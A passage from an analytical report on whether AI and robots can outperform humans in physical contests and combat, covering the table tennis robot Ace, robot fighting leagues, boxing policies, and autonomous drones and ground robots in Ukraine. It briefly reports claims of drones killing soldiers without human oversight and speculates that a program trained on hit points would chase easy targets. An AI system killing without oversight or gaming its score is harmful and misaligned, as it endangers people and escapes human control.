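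Ace is a custom-built arm that tracks the game with cameras around the court. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), nine ordinary cameras locate the ball to within millimetres 200 times a second. Three other systems measure the ball's spin up to 700 times a second, using event-based sensors that record only changes in the scene. Spin bends the ball's flight and changes how it bounces.

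Ace reacts in about 20 milliseconds, while an elite player takes roughly 230. A ball moving at 20 metres per second travels 4.6 metres in 230 milliseconds, more than the length of the table. A person therefore has to start moving before seeing much of the shot, based on the opponent's body and racket. The ball travels only 40 centimetres in 20 milliseconds, so Ace can wait and respond to the ball itself.

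The robot learned its strokes by reinforcement learning in simulation. Training used two networks: a policy that chose the movements and a critic that estimated how well the robot was doing. The critic had perfect information about the simulated ball, while the policy received only imperfect readings like those from real cameras. Sony's engineers found that a policy trained this way learned to combine its readings and anticipate the ball's path. The robot used only the policy in matches, so it didn't need perfect information to play.

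Peter Dürr, the project's lead engineer, said his team discovered only after the robot faced harder smashes from stronger opponents that their simulator overestimated air resistance. Shots that landed on the simulated table flew too far in reality. The team corrected the simulator with data from matches and retrained the robot, so the robot depended on good human opponents even though it practised in simulation.

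In April 2025 Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, won three of five matches against elite players but lost both matches against professionals. The elite players had more than ten years of experience and trained about 20 hours a week (heise online, *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*). Ace's designers then gave it a larger policy network, stronger motors and a lighter base, and rewarded it for moving early to where the ball would arrive. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports the improved robot's results against eight professionals.

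| Player | Best world ranking | Date in 2026 | External umpires | Ace's match win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao (woman) | 195 | 17 February | No | 100% |
| Shiomi (woman) | 32 | 26 February | No | 75% |
| Ono (man) | 296 | 4 March | No | 0% |
| Shiomi, second session | 32 | 18 March | No | 100% |
| Okano (man) | 179 | 18 March | No | 100% |
| Kihara (woman) | 13 | 25 March | Yes | 100% |
| Ryuzaki (man) | 99 | 25 March | Yes | 33% |
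| Igarashi (man) | 211 | 25 March | Yes | 50% |
| Hirano (woman) | 5 | 21 April | Yes | 100% |

Ace beat seven of the eight at least once. Sony AI concludes that Ace can consistently outperform professionals, but this fits its results against women much better than those against men. It won at least three-quarters of its matches in every session against a woman, but did so against only one of the four men. Miu Hirano, a double Olympic silver medallist, thought that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. She expected men with better serves or more power to break through its defence.

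Other reasons for caution are that Sony AI is reporting on its own robot and that five of the nine sessions had no outside umpires. Some games ended 11–10, although the sport's standard rules require a two-point lead, so luck may have decided a few of them. The sessions were also short, and every player started with no experience of playing Ace. Shiomi did worse in her second session, three weeks after her first, which is weak evidence that players don't quickly learn how to beat Ace. But people had much longer to find KataGo's weakness, and Ace's designers were probably improving the robot between her sessions.

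John Billingsley, a retired professor of mechatronics, complained in Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026) that the team had "used sledgehammer techniques". His criticism is fair if the question is whether Ace plays as skilfully as a person with the same senses, because Ace had a direct measurement of the ball's spin and Hirano didn't. Ace would also have trouble using that advantage in a fight, because twelve camera systems set up around a court would be no use in an unfamiliar building.

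Hirano also noticed an advantage that might carry over to fighting more easily. She usually exploits her opponent's emotions, for example by attacking more when the other player seems discouraged, but Ace showed none. It also moved into position early and stopped before hitting, so she couldn't predict where the ball would go. Boxers also watch each other for signs of fear, tiredness or an approaching punch, and a robot could show fewer of those signs without being any better at boxing.

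### Running

The winning robot in Beijing's half-marathon for humanoids took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds in 2025. In 2026 the winning time was 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record of 57:20. At the robot games in August 2026, robots also beat the human record for 100 metres.

Robots have improved faster at running than at any of the other sports, but running is the weakest evidence about fighting because a runner doesn't have to respond to anyone. The main difficulties are keeping balance, delivering enough power and stopping the motors from overheating, and a robot could overcome all of them while a person steered it. The 2025 winner, Tiangong Ultra, followed a human guide who ran ahead of it, and its team changed its batteries three times. Finishing times alone don't show whether a robot steered itself or how much help it had.

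Even so, the times weaken one objection to the forecast. By 2026, speed in a straight line was no longer an obstacle, though someone watching the 2025 race could reasonably have argued that humanoids would be too slow and clumsy to threaten an athlete for many years.

### How close these sports come to fighting

The table compares the sports on the features that matter most for a fight. "Instrumented surroundings" means sensors placed around the machine rather than on it.

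| Sport | Contact with opponents | Instrumented surroundings | Recovery from error | Years to human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone racing | Accidental collisions and turbulence | None during the races; Swift's designers used motion capture beforehand | Poor; hitting a gate usually ends the race | 6 from the first competition to Swift; 9 to MonoRace |
| Table tennis | None, only through the ball | Twelve camera systems | Easy; a miss costs one point | About 6 from the start of Ace; 43 from the first robots |
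| Running | None | Not needed; the route is fixed | Possible; the 2025 half-marathon winner fell once and finished | 1 from the first humanoid half-marathon |

All three sports fit within the forecast's twenty years if we count from the start of a serious competition or project. As with the games, though, the starting point matters, and table tennis took more than twice as long if we count from the first robots. For boxing or wrestling, it is unclear whether the starting point was years ago or is still to come.

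The table also leaves out sports in which robots did worse. Self-driving vehicles have competed since DARPA's desert races of 2004 and 2005. But in 2024, the best autonomous car in A2RL's first season on a racetrack was still 10 seconds slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat, according to *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026). GT Sophy's team had beaten top drivers in the video game Gran Turismo three years earlier, so success in a realistic racing game did not quickly lead to success on a track. That delay was longer than GT Sophy took to master the game. It may still turn out to be short, since the teams and methods were different and lap times improved a great deal in the league's second season.

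Drone racing is closer to air combat than to any other kind of fighting. In both, the machines share airspace and move near their physical limits, and one mistake can leave them unable to continue. But racers are trying to get past each other, while a hostile pilot might ram the other drone or block a gate. Swift and MonoRace could not detect other drones, so a pilot allowed to use these tactics could probably have beaten both without flying especially fast.

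Ace has to deal with an opponent's deception and changes of tactics, which makes table tennis a better model of the contest between two boxers. But it is a poor model of the physical side of boxing because the net keeps the players apart. Hirano could never unbalance the robot, damage it or block its cameras. Ace could also lose ten points and still win the game, whereas a boxing robot could lose the fight by misjudging one punch.

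Machines have therefore shown most of the speed and precision that a fight requires, and Ace has shown that a machine can use both against a person trying to make it fail. None of these machines has shown that it can do this while an opponent is pushing it. Simulators are also least accurate when modeling contact, so quick progress in these sports is a poor guide to how long robots will take to learn to fight at close quarters. It is a better guide to progress in air combat, where opponents rarely touch.

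## Humanoid robots in unarmed fights

No public report describes an autonomous robot beating a trained fighter hand to hand. Humanoid robots fought in front of crowds in 2025 and 2026, and one kicked a man across a cage, but people chose the moves in most of these bouts. The fights are good evidence that a humanoid can kick hard and get up after falling, but they provide much less evidence about whether software can choose when to strike.

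| Event | Fighters | Who chose the moves |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing tournament, Hangzhou, May 2025 | Unitree G1 robots against each other | Human operators |
| URKL opening bout, Shenzhen, July 2026 | Two EngineAI T800 robots | Reports conflict |
| World Humanoid Robot Games, Beijing, August 2026 | Robots in three weight classes | People, at least in part |
| REK event, San Francisco, September 2026 | Three robots, one at a time, against Frankie LaPenna | A human operator |

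### Who was fighting

Only the San Francisco event put a person in the ring, and early coverage credited the robot with the win. NDTV Sports' *World's First Human vs Robot MMA Fight Goes Viral* (2026) described a clip that ended with LaPenna on the canvas, and reported that REK had claimed victory on Instagram. L.A. Times' *'Human vs. Robot' cage match was a hit* (2026) gave a fuller account, in which LaPenna won two of his three bouts. He easily beat a "child robot". The second robot kicked him across the mat, but it fell while throwing another kick and its head came off. He took the third robot to the ground several times before he tired and asked to stop.

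REK's operator therefore won one of three bouts, and that win was against an entertainer who ran out of energy. The score is unofficial because the event had no scorecard or licensed referee, according to Mediafax's *Terminator vs. influencer. Cum s-a încheiat primul duel om-robot*. Mediafax adds that the operator used a virtual reality system. REK recruits operators through a video game, and Tom's Hardware's *Robotics startup has real human vs. robot cage match* (2026) reports that the game's best players can qualify to pilot a real robot.

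People also controlled much of the fighting at the World Humanoid Robot Games, which made freestyle fighting an official event in 2026. Global Times (2026) interviewed an operator from Peking University's team, himself a boxer, who found that judging distance and timing through a robot had much in common with boxing. Chen Jing, a technology researcher, told the newspaper that the robots were not yet fully autonomous and that fights without human control were still some way off. At a boxing tournament in Singapore, people directed the robots' movements and punches, according to Fakti.bg.

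The hardest case to judge is the Ultimate Robot Knock-out Legend (URKL), a league run by the Shenzhen company EngineAI. All 32 teams use the same robot, the T800, and may write their own software for it. In the opening bout on 16 July, the robot Matador beat White Eagle three rounds to two. am730's *深圳全球首場機械人格鬥聯賽* (2026) reported that the robots aimed and attacked on their own. But 智东西's *全球首场机器人格斗赛开幕，机器人上演组合拳、跳舞嘲讽与绝地反击* (2026) listed the rules, which allowed any method of control, and Sibnet's *Первые «бои без правил» роботов-гуманоидов стартовали в Китае* reported that teams could steer by hand or use their own AI.

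These reports may be compatible, because a robot that works out how to aim a kick after a person presses the kick button has, in a sense, aimed on its own. None of the three establishes which method either team used that night. *夯爆了！全球首个人形机器人自由格斗联赛开打* (周 and 邢, 2026) describes the bout as a warm-up to demonstrate the rules, so the later rounds of the tournament should be better evidence.

In the bout's most famous moment, White Eagle kicked Matador's head off, and Matador kept punching. Zhang (2026), in *Robots battle with punches, high kicks and even fight on*, attributes this to systems in the robot's torso. But a person steering from outside the ring could also have kept sight of the opponent after the robot lost its head, so this moment also leaves open whether Matador was fighting autonomously.

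### The skills in a fight

The robots' own software controls their balance and gets them up after a fall. In the first round of the URKL bout, White Eagle landed a kick, fell over from its own momentum and quickly stood up again without help. Its balance was still poor by a fighter's standards. It went on to miss several attacks and fall, whereas a person who misses a kick usually stays standing.

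How much a fall matters depends on the rules. At the Beijing games, a robot that went down lost the round if it didn't get up within ten seconds. Its opponent earned six points for the knockdown, compared with one for an effective strike and three for a sweep or a difficult kick. In mixed martial arts, the opponent can follow a falling fighter to the ground and hold him there, so a robot could not count on ten undisturbed seconds to get up.

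Judging distance is harder to credit to the robots, because their operators did much of it. The team that won the 58 kg class in Beijing had trained its robot's punches and turns on recordings of human movement. A team member said that facing the opponent accurately and landing a clean hit were what mattered in the ring. Several teams in that class used the same model of robot but fought in different styles, which suggests that operators' and programmers' choices greatly affected the fights.

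Reading an opponent means noticing what he is about to do and acting before he does it. Operators can do this for a teleoperated robot, so the public bouts don't test whether a machine can. At URKL, Matador shook its head at White Eagle, and White Eagle danced, but these taunts aren't evidence that the robots could read each other, because the rules gave teams points for taunting.

Grappling has the least evidence behind it. URKL and the Beijing games rewarded strikes and knockdowns, so teams had little reason to teach a robot to hold or throw anyone. LaPenna, an amateur, took one of REK's robots down several times, and a trained wrestler would probably do it more easily. The robot kept getting up, but LaPenna was not a wrestler trying to pin it. Simulated practice would also help less with grappling because the contact is sustained.

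### Programs that choose their own punches

Research on autonomous boxing is further along than the public fights suggest, although most of the results come from simulation. The clearest example is RoboStriker, the boxing program that learned from recordings of professionals. Its boxing policy outputs 32 numbers, and a second network, trained on the boxers' movements, converts them into target positions for the robot's 29 joints. Yin and colleagues used this indirect control to keep the robot upright. It also means that nearly any output from the policy produces movement something like boxing.

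In simulation, RoboStriker won every bout against a policy that had learned by self-play to command the joints directly, and 92.5% of bouts against a version of that policy with an added reward for moving like a human boxer. Each figure comes from about 82,000 bouts. A version of RoboStriker with 64 numbers instead of 32 copied the recorded movements slightly more accurately, but won only 39% of its bouts against the 32-number version.

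Practice against a moving opponent was also essential. RoboStriker won 95% of its bouts against a policy that had practised only against a motionless robot. To stop the program forgetting how to beat older styles, the researchers gave each side two policies. One learned to beat the current opponent, the other imitated the first one's past behaviour, and each side fought with a mixture of the two. RoboStriker won 76% of its bouts against a program that had trained only against the latest version of its opponent.

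Yin and colleagues then ran the policies on two real G1 robots. The robots chose their own movements and stayed stable while exchanging blows, which makes this a better example of autonomous fighting than anything REK staged. But the researchers reported no win rates from the real bouts, and the robots relied on cameras around the room to locate each other. The cameras tracked markers on each robot's pelvis 100 times a second and supplied the robots' relative positions, much as Ace's cameras supplied the position of the ball.

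The policy also lacks information that would matter against a human opponent. Its only inputs about the other fighter are the direction and distance from the robot's fists to the opponent's torso, and from the opponent's fists to the robot's torso. It receives nothing about the opponent's legs. That is reasonable for boxing, but the policy would have no warning of a kick or of someone crouching to grab the robot's knees.

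The scoring makes the simulated punches look more dangerous than they are. RoboStriker landed 68.5% of its attempts against one rival, but a punch counted if it hit with more than 10 newtons of force, which is about the weight of a litre of water and which a boxer would hardly notice. A bout ended as soon as any part of a robot other than its feet touched the ground, so these results don't show whether RoboStriker could get up and continue.

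*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) trains programs under different rules. Two G1 robots box in an arena ten metres square, and each loses hit points when the other strikes its head or torso. The robot with more points left when time runs out wins. These rules encourage punching more than rules that let a program win by waiting for its opponent to topple.

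Ma and colleagues entered a program from that line of work, RoboStriker, and four versions of their own HoloBoxing in a simulated league of 150 bouts. The seven-minute version of HoloBoxing lost 4–6 to RoboStriker but finished above it, in second place behind a version that had trained for longer. Ten bouts are too few to rank two programs, since RoboStriker would win at least six of them 38% of the time even if the two programs were equal. The league only ranked the six programs against one another, so nobody knows how any of them would do against a person.

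### What a fair match would need

Matching the fighters' weights is a sensible start, but the published figures make even that difficult. The video of the San Francisco event listed the Terminator robot at 200 pounds, close to LaPenna's 205. T3 identified it as a T800, which weighs 75 kg, or about 165 pounds, according to Yicai Global's *World's First Commercial Humanoid Robot Fighting League Launches in China*. The costume may have added some weight. LaPenna could have outweighed the robot by 5 to 40 pounds, which would help explain how he kept knocking robots down.

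Equal weight would still leave the robot with harder fists and feet. The average force of a blow is roughly

F = mv / t

where m is the mass behind the blow, v is its speed and t is the time it takes to stop. Suppose that 5 kg of a leg arrives at 8 metres per second. If flesh and padding give way and the leg stops in 20 thousandths of a second, the average force is 2,000 newtons. If a rigid foot stops in half that time, the force doubles to 4,000. For comparison, REK's video claimed a kick of 850 pounds for the Terminator robot, or about 3,800 newtons. Padding lengthens the stopping time, so it makes the match both safer and fairer, and organisers could measure how much each fighter's padding reduces a standard blow.

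A robot's power needs a limit for the same reason that acceleration does in air combat. VietNamNet's *Robot hình người tung cú đá vào đầu, hạ gục đối thủ* lists a maximum torque of 450 newton-metres for the T800's strongest joints. One solution is to cap the speed and force of the robot's blows at levels that human fighters of the same weight have reached.

A machine can outlast a person, but public bouts are poor evidence of how long one robot can fight. VietNamNet reports that the T800's cooling lets it work hard for about four hours, far longer than a URKL bout of five five-minute rounds. But URKL let each team use up to five robots and swap one in during a time-out. Competitors in Beijing also told Global Times that a robot's battery level affected how it executed its moves. A fair match against a human would allow only one robot and one battery per bout, because the human can't be replaced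 partway through.

Robots also feel no pain, which changes the tactics on both sides. A boxer can wear down a human opponent with body punches and make him afraid to come forward. Neither works on a robot, and LaPenna hurt his own hand by punching metal. A robot can take three punches in order to land one. Scoring by clean hits would remove most of this advantage, because the opponent would score a point for each clean punch the robot took. A fight to a finish would keep the advantage, which seems right if we want to know who would win a real fight, where durability counts. A robot might win a fight to a finish years before it could win on points, so reports of its victory would need to state which rules applied.

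### Why proof may come late

Safety concerns make either kind of match hard to arrange. Liu Yiliang, a member of Peking University's team, told Global Times that humanoids could already serve as sparring partners to some extent, but that their rigid bodies were a major obstacle to fights with people. Yicai Global reported that a T800 sparred with a Thai boxing champion in a demonstration at URKL's launch event. This is the closest reported event to the forecast, but a demonstration has no winner, and the two sides may have agreed on the moves.

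Researchers can make a robot safe to fight by limiting its strength, but it might then lose to someone it could beat at full strength. They can also use a weaker human, as REK did, but a win is then little evidence that the robot could beat a trained fighter. Even one full-strength bout would not be enough, because a fighter would need many hours of sparring to learn the robot's habits, just as people needed time to find KataGo's weakness, and few fighters would accept that many blows from a metal leg.

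California's order against REK's fights between robots and people adds a further delay. Cix Liv, REK's chief executive, argues that the law covers only matches between two persons. He told the L.A. Times that REK was avoiding fights between robots and people for now and might hold them in Las Vegas instead. Kazpravda.kz reported that REK also plans to use fully autonomous robots eventually, which would still endanger their opponents even without a human operator.

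An autonomous robot could therefore become good enough to beat professionals some years before anyone proves it in public. But safety is not a good explanation for why no autonomous robot has publicly beaten one so far. Liv, who has commercial reasons to praise his machines, said they were ready for amateurs but "not actual MMA fighters yet", even though a person was choosing their moves.

Safer tests could supply some of the missing evidence. A robot and a boxer could each try to touch the other lightly, with a strict limit on force. This would test timing, control of distance and the ability to read an opponent, but it wouldn't show whether the robot could stay standing under heavy blows.

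A human fighter could also steer one T800 against another that chose its own moves. Both sides would have the same weight, power and battery, and nobody would get hurt. The comparison would somewhat favour the machine, since the operator has to work through a controller or headset. URKL may already be producing such bouts, because it allows both human and autonomous control. Its finals run from December 2026 to January 2027 (罗, 2026, *人形机器人自由格斗联赛揭幕战在深圳打响*). If EngineAI publishes how each team controlled its robot, the results could show whether software has begun to beat human operators.

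## Drones and ground robots in war

The argument's third premise, that combat needs only the skills AI has shown in contests, is least plausible for war. Drones now cause most casualties in Ukraine, but people still steer most of these drones and usually choose their targets. Software has taken over some tasks within an attack, mainly the last stretch of a drone's flight. That stretch is the part of war most like a contest, because the target is already known and the drone either hits it or misses.

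### How war differs from a match

The conditions of a war can change within months, while a game usually keeps the same rules from training to the final. Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian military spokesman as saying that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults because drones could now strike up to 20 kilometres from the front. A program that had learned to stop tank attacks in 2022 would have a skill that is now rarely needed. OpenAI also had to keep up with changes to Dota 2, but the game's publisher announced them, and an enemy does not announce changes in how it fights.

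AI systems have few real examples of the most important events in war to learn from. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, raised this problem in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, asking what data could train a system to recognise a surprise attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to predict an American attack from signs such as stockpiles in blood banks. The KGB judged its agents by how much information they brought in, so the agents supplied bogus data. There was also no real attack to check VRYAN's predictions against, whereas the Go program KataGo learns the true result of every game it plays.

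Soldiers also have to know when to stop fighting. In the summer of 2025, two Russian soldiers raised their hands and surrendered to Ukrainian ground robots and drones, with no infantry present. *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) reports that a pilot miles away was controlling the machines, so a person could recognise the surrender. Training a policy only to win bouts would not teach it to treat raised hands differently from any other movement. Nor would it teach the policy to spare civilians, since no game in the earlier tables has bystanders.

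Most contests have a single goal, and the score measures it exactly. Ukrainian units earn points for verified hits on soldiers and equipment, and can exchange the points for drones and other gear. But the points don't measure progress towards winning the war. A program trained to collect them might chase easy targets while the enemy took a town, and might neglect anything that earned no points.

### What the casualty figures measure

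Ukraine's Defence Ministry said in October 2026 that its drones had killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since January. By Ukraine's official count, drones caused 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian casualties in September, or about 70%. Latvian intelligence estimated in January that drones caused 70 to 80% of the dead and wounded on both sides, according to Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible*.

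Some higher percentages count targets or strikes rather than casualties. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that drones destroy over 80% of Russian targets, according to hirado.hu's *Ukrajnai háború* (2026), but a target can be an empty truck. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, quotes a figure for strikes from Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister.

Dagens' *Even Russia now seems to acknowledge* (2026) attributes 96% of Russian casualties in March to drones, which is hard to reconcile with other figures. Kyiv Independent reports almost 34,000 casualties from drones that month, so all other weapons would have caused only about 1,400. In September, other weapons caused about 13,500. A tenfold increase in six months seems unlikely, and a change in how total casualties were counted is a better explanation.

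The Ukrainian figures also come from one side in the war. The ministry says it has video of every drone hit and that a separate body verifies it, which is better than relying on units' own reports. But drones film their targets and artillery shells don't, so video records probably miss fewer drone casualties than artillery casualties. It is safe to conclude that drones cause most casualties, but the exact share is uncertain. None of these figures separates drones that people steer from drones that steer themselves.

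### Who steers the drones

Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones in 2024, but only about 10,000 of them (about 0.5%) definitely used AI guidance, according to a report described in Breaking Defense (2025). The share has probably grown since, but *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) still describes AI-enabled drones as a small percentage.

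VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack in which people found the target, decided to strike it and flew the drone most of the way before AI took over. Reconnaissance had suggested that a Russian drone crew was moving into some abandoned warehouses. Two Ukrainian pilots tried to hit the site with ordinary drones, but Russian jamming cut their links and both drones crashed. A third pilot then flew a partly autonomous drone called Bumblebee there. His navigator confirmed the target by comparing the camera image with a map, and the pilot switched control to the AI. The drone lost contact on its way down but still hit the warehouse.

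Software has its strongest case for beating people in this last stretch. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites research by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, which found that automatic guidance raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%. One or two drones could then do the work of eight or nine. The figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers rather than a controlled test, and manufacturers have a commercial interest in high figures. Much of the gain also comes from not needing a radio link or a skilled pilot. We don't know whether the software would beat an excellent pilot with a clear signal, though few pilots have a clear signal on a jammed battlefield.

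Software also handles tasks such as navigating without satellite signals and picking out possible targets in camera images. A Ukrainian programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* calls this "task-level autonomy". An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* doubted that operators would disappear even in the medium term. He worried that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could make an error and endanger civilians or its own side.

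A few reports describe weapons that find and attack targets on their own. RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots* quotes the analyst Justin Bronk on Brimstone, a British missile that can find and attack vehicles inside an area its operators assign. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that around mid-2024 ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some without human oversight. Ukraine, which officially bans such attacks, has not confirmed the claim. Small Wars Journal says this would be the first publicly reported case, but LSJ cites an earlier United Nations report that autonomous weapons had attacked retreating fighters in Libya.

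Even if Kokhanovskyy is right, his account doesn't show that the drones did better than human pilots would have. An academic cited in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* concluded instead that the test must have shown the military value of keeping humans involved. That conclusion is also too strong, since Ukraine may have held back because of its own ban or because it feared hitting its own troops.

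### Ground robots

Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times as many as in January. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports that the vast majority were simple supply runs. Drones overhead have made it too dangerous for ordinary vehicles to approach the front, so robots carry loads that people used to drive. The mission count therefore measures how widely the army uses robots rather than how well they fight.

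The best evidence that robots can fight comes from late 2025, when the Ukrainian army said that one robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days. No soldiers were at the position, but a person steered the robot, and people had to maintain and reload it every 48 hours, according to Kirichenko (2026) in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*. He argues that robots can't replace infantry. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the think tank RUSI, also expects robots to struggle to hold territory and compares them to tanks without infantry support, according to Kottasová and colleagues. The 45-day defence is some evidence that robots can hold territory, but a single success doesn't show how many similar robots the Russians destroyed.

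Robots have also replaced fewer people than one might expect from the number of missions. In Verkkouutiset's *Näin taistelurobotit moukaroivat hyökkääjää*, the Ukrainian captain Oleksandr Yabchanka said in 2025 that each robot needs a crew, so his battalion had reduced risk but not personnel. But the commander of the unit that took the two prisoners said in April 2026 that the goal was to replace a third of infantry with drones and robots within the year.

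Ground robots have only begun to drive themselves in combat. In November 2026 soldiers from Ukraine's National Guard reported that a robot had driven nearly 20 kilometres on a combat mission without an operator's intervention. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) reports that the soldiers had chosen the route and scanned it with a laser beforehand. This was easier than the test proposed for small-unit combat, in which machines would have to choose their own routes through unfamiliar terrain. Autonomous driving was still useful because it left the soldiers free to watch for mines and ambushes. UA.News also reports that ground robots carry out at most 0.3% of medical evacuations, in which a rough ride or a wrong turn could kill the passenger.

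### Could AI command before it replaces infantry?

The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke argue in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023) that machines will take over decisions in war before the physical work. Scharre had called teams in which people direct machines "centaurs", after the creature with a human head and a horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke expect more teams in which AI directs people, which they call "minotaurs", after the creature with a bull's head and a human body.

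They start by observing that AI is better at the thinking involved in war than robots are at the movement, and is improving faster. Software can combine reports from many sensors to identify targets, while robots still can't cope with mud, snow and buildings. At sea, software could choose routes and run air defences, but people would still have to load weapons and repair engines. They think success with aircraft has hidden this difference, because a drone has few obstacles to avoid and nothing to pick up. Work is already divided this way in Amazon's warehouses, where software decides which goods to ship and tells people what to fetch.

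If AI speeds up battle, an army that waits for human decisions will lose to one that doesn't. Soldiers could come to obey machines without being ordered to. Suppose a headset warns a squad about a threat, using sensor data the soldiers can't see. Ignoring a usually reliable warning would put the whole squad at risk, so the soldiers gradually start treating the headset's advice as orders. People also tend to trust automated systems too much, which makes this change easier.

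The premise about abilities is weaker than it looks. AI may be closer to human level at choosing targets than at clearing a building, but that doesn't put it close to human level at command. Sparrow and Henschke say machines would already direct operations better than people if war were only a matter of moving units on a screen. They say the obstacle is that simulations don't represent weapons, terrain and people accurately enough. An AI general would therefore also face a reality gap, one harder to measure than a robot's because nobody can replay a war to check the simulator.

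Scharre objects that AI copes badly with unexpected situations and moral judgements. Sparrow and Henschke reply that such judgements can be easy in some settings, since every tank or submarine in an area may be a legitimate target. This reply is stronger for war at sea than in a town, where a man with a rifle may be about to surrender. Other objections are ethical. A machine that sends soldiers to their deaths may treat them as mere tools, and it may be unclear whom their parents should blame. Sparrow and Henschke take these worries seriously, but point out that human commanders also send people to die for larger purposes. These objections concern whether armies should accept AI command, not whether it would win.

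The evidence from Ukraine is mixed. Sparrow said in Monash University's *Cyborg soldiers of the future* that the Ukrainian military was already using an algorithm to assign targets to weapons, much as Uber assigns drivers to passengers. But in the drone attacks described above, people choose the target and software flies the last stretch, so humans still direct the machines. Sparrow and Henschke could answer that flying is the easy kind of movement and that Ukraine's policy, rather than the limits of AI, keeps people in charge. They also admit that the distinction between humans directing machines and machines directing humans is overdrawn, because an AI squad leader might report to a human officer. Their argument makes it plausible that AI will outperform human commanders before it outperforms infantry, but they give no date for either.

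### Will combat become too fast for people?

Even if AI made worse decisions than people, it could replace them because it is faster. Navy ships have carried automated defences since the 1980s because several missiles can arrive at once, too quickly for a person to approve each shot. Scharre expects automated fighting to spread over several decades, until thousands of drones on each side react to one another along a whole front. People would be able to change the drones' general instructions but not control individual moves. He fears a "flash war" that escalates before anyone can stop it, like the sudden crashes automated trading has caused in financial markets.

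The case for AI outfighting humans is strongest in defence. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine’s Frontline* argues that when many drones attack at once, waiting for a person to approve every interception can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised machine fire. Under the definition used here, a machine that wins such fights because it is fast outperforms people, even if its decisions are crude. But speed also leaves less time to catch mistakes. Scharre mentions that the automated Patriot air defence system was involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003, and that militaries have rarely used such systems in their automated modes in war.

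Winning one exchange quickly doesn't decide a campaign. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, reports in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 10, 2026* that Russia needed 14 months to take the town of Toretsk and 26 months to take most of Chasiv Yar. In 2025 it captured about 0.8% of Ukraine's territory, according to ISW figures in Dagens' *Up to 9 out of 10 Russian soldiers killed* (2026). Drones seem to have slowed the war because they let each side see the other gathering for an assault. Latvian intelligence concluded that drones make the fighting more dynamic locally but a strategic breakthrough less likely, and that Western aid and political support would decide the outcome.

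Faster decisions may change little. Suppose an army needs ten days to prepare an assault: one for its officers to make decisions and nine to move troops and ammunition. An AI that decided instantly would shorten the preparation by only 10%. It would help more if it also found a quicker way to move the ammunition, but that advantage would come from better planning rather than faster decisions.

This reply has limits, since an army that lost nearly every exchange would eventually run out of soldiers. Both sides in Ukraine have drones, so neither has shown what a large and lasting advantage in speed would do. Uncrewed weapons can also change a campaign for reasons other than speed. Ukrainian naval drones sank or damaged more than a dozen Russian warships and forced the rest of the Black Sea Fleet out of occupied Crimea, according to Kirichenko. Scharre says that success mattered because of cost,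 since boats worth a few tens of millions of dollars in total disabled ships worth hundreds of millions.

### Humans with machines against humans alone

The casualty figures from Ukraine show that people with drones can kill many soldiers, including soldiers who have drones of their own, but not that drones could win without people directing them. The forecast needs evidence about machines that choose their own actions. In a real war, these machines would have to beat people who also use machines, which is harder than beating people without machines.

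The table compares tasks rather than whole armies, because the evidence differs so much between tasks.

| Task | Who does it in late 2026 | How machines compare with people |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a drone through jamming to a chosen target | Often a pilot, sometimes software | Software is better, judging by the reported hit rates |
| Shooting down several fast missiles at once | Software, after people activate it | Software is faster, but has little wartime record in automated mode |
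| Carrying supplies near the front | Mostly robots that people steer | Robots reduce the risk to people, but mostly under human control |
| Holding a position | Infantry, and occasionally a robot that a person steers | One reported 45-day success under human control |
| Choosing whom to attack | Usually people, with some help from software | No public comparison of results |
| Clearing a building | Infantry | No comparison |
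| Commanding a campaign | People | No comparison |

Machines have the clearest advantage in the first two rows, where the task is short and someone has already decided what to attack or defend. Scharre adds that the drones over Ukraine mostly don't cooperate with one another. Ten thousand drones that each found their own target would be very different from ten thousand that worked together, so progress in the first row may be weak evidence of progress in the last.

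An army could compare AI and human command in an exercise. It could give two equal forces the same equipment, have a human staff direct one and an AI direct the other, and then swap the forces and repeat. Soldiers would do the physical work on both sides, so the result would not depend on robots' physical abilities. The war in Ukraine can't provide this comparison because people command both armies.

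## What a single milestone can support

Nobody has run that exercise, or any of the four tests proposed at the start, so forecasters have to rely on existing results. The most cited is an AI program's 5–0 win over a fighter pilot in simulated dogfights in 2020. A result like this can be good evidence that a program was better than one opponent on one day. It is much weaker evidence about how the program would do against other opponents or in other conditions, and hardly any evidence about when AI will outfight humans.

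### What five wins out of five show

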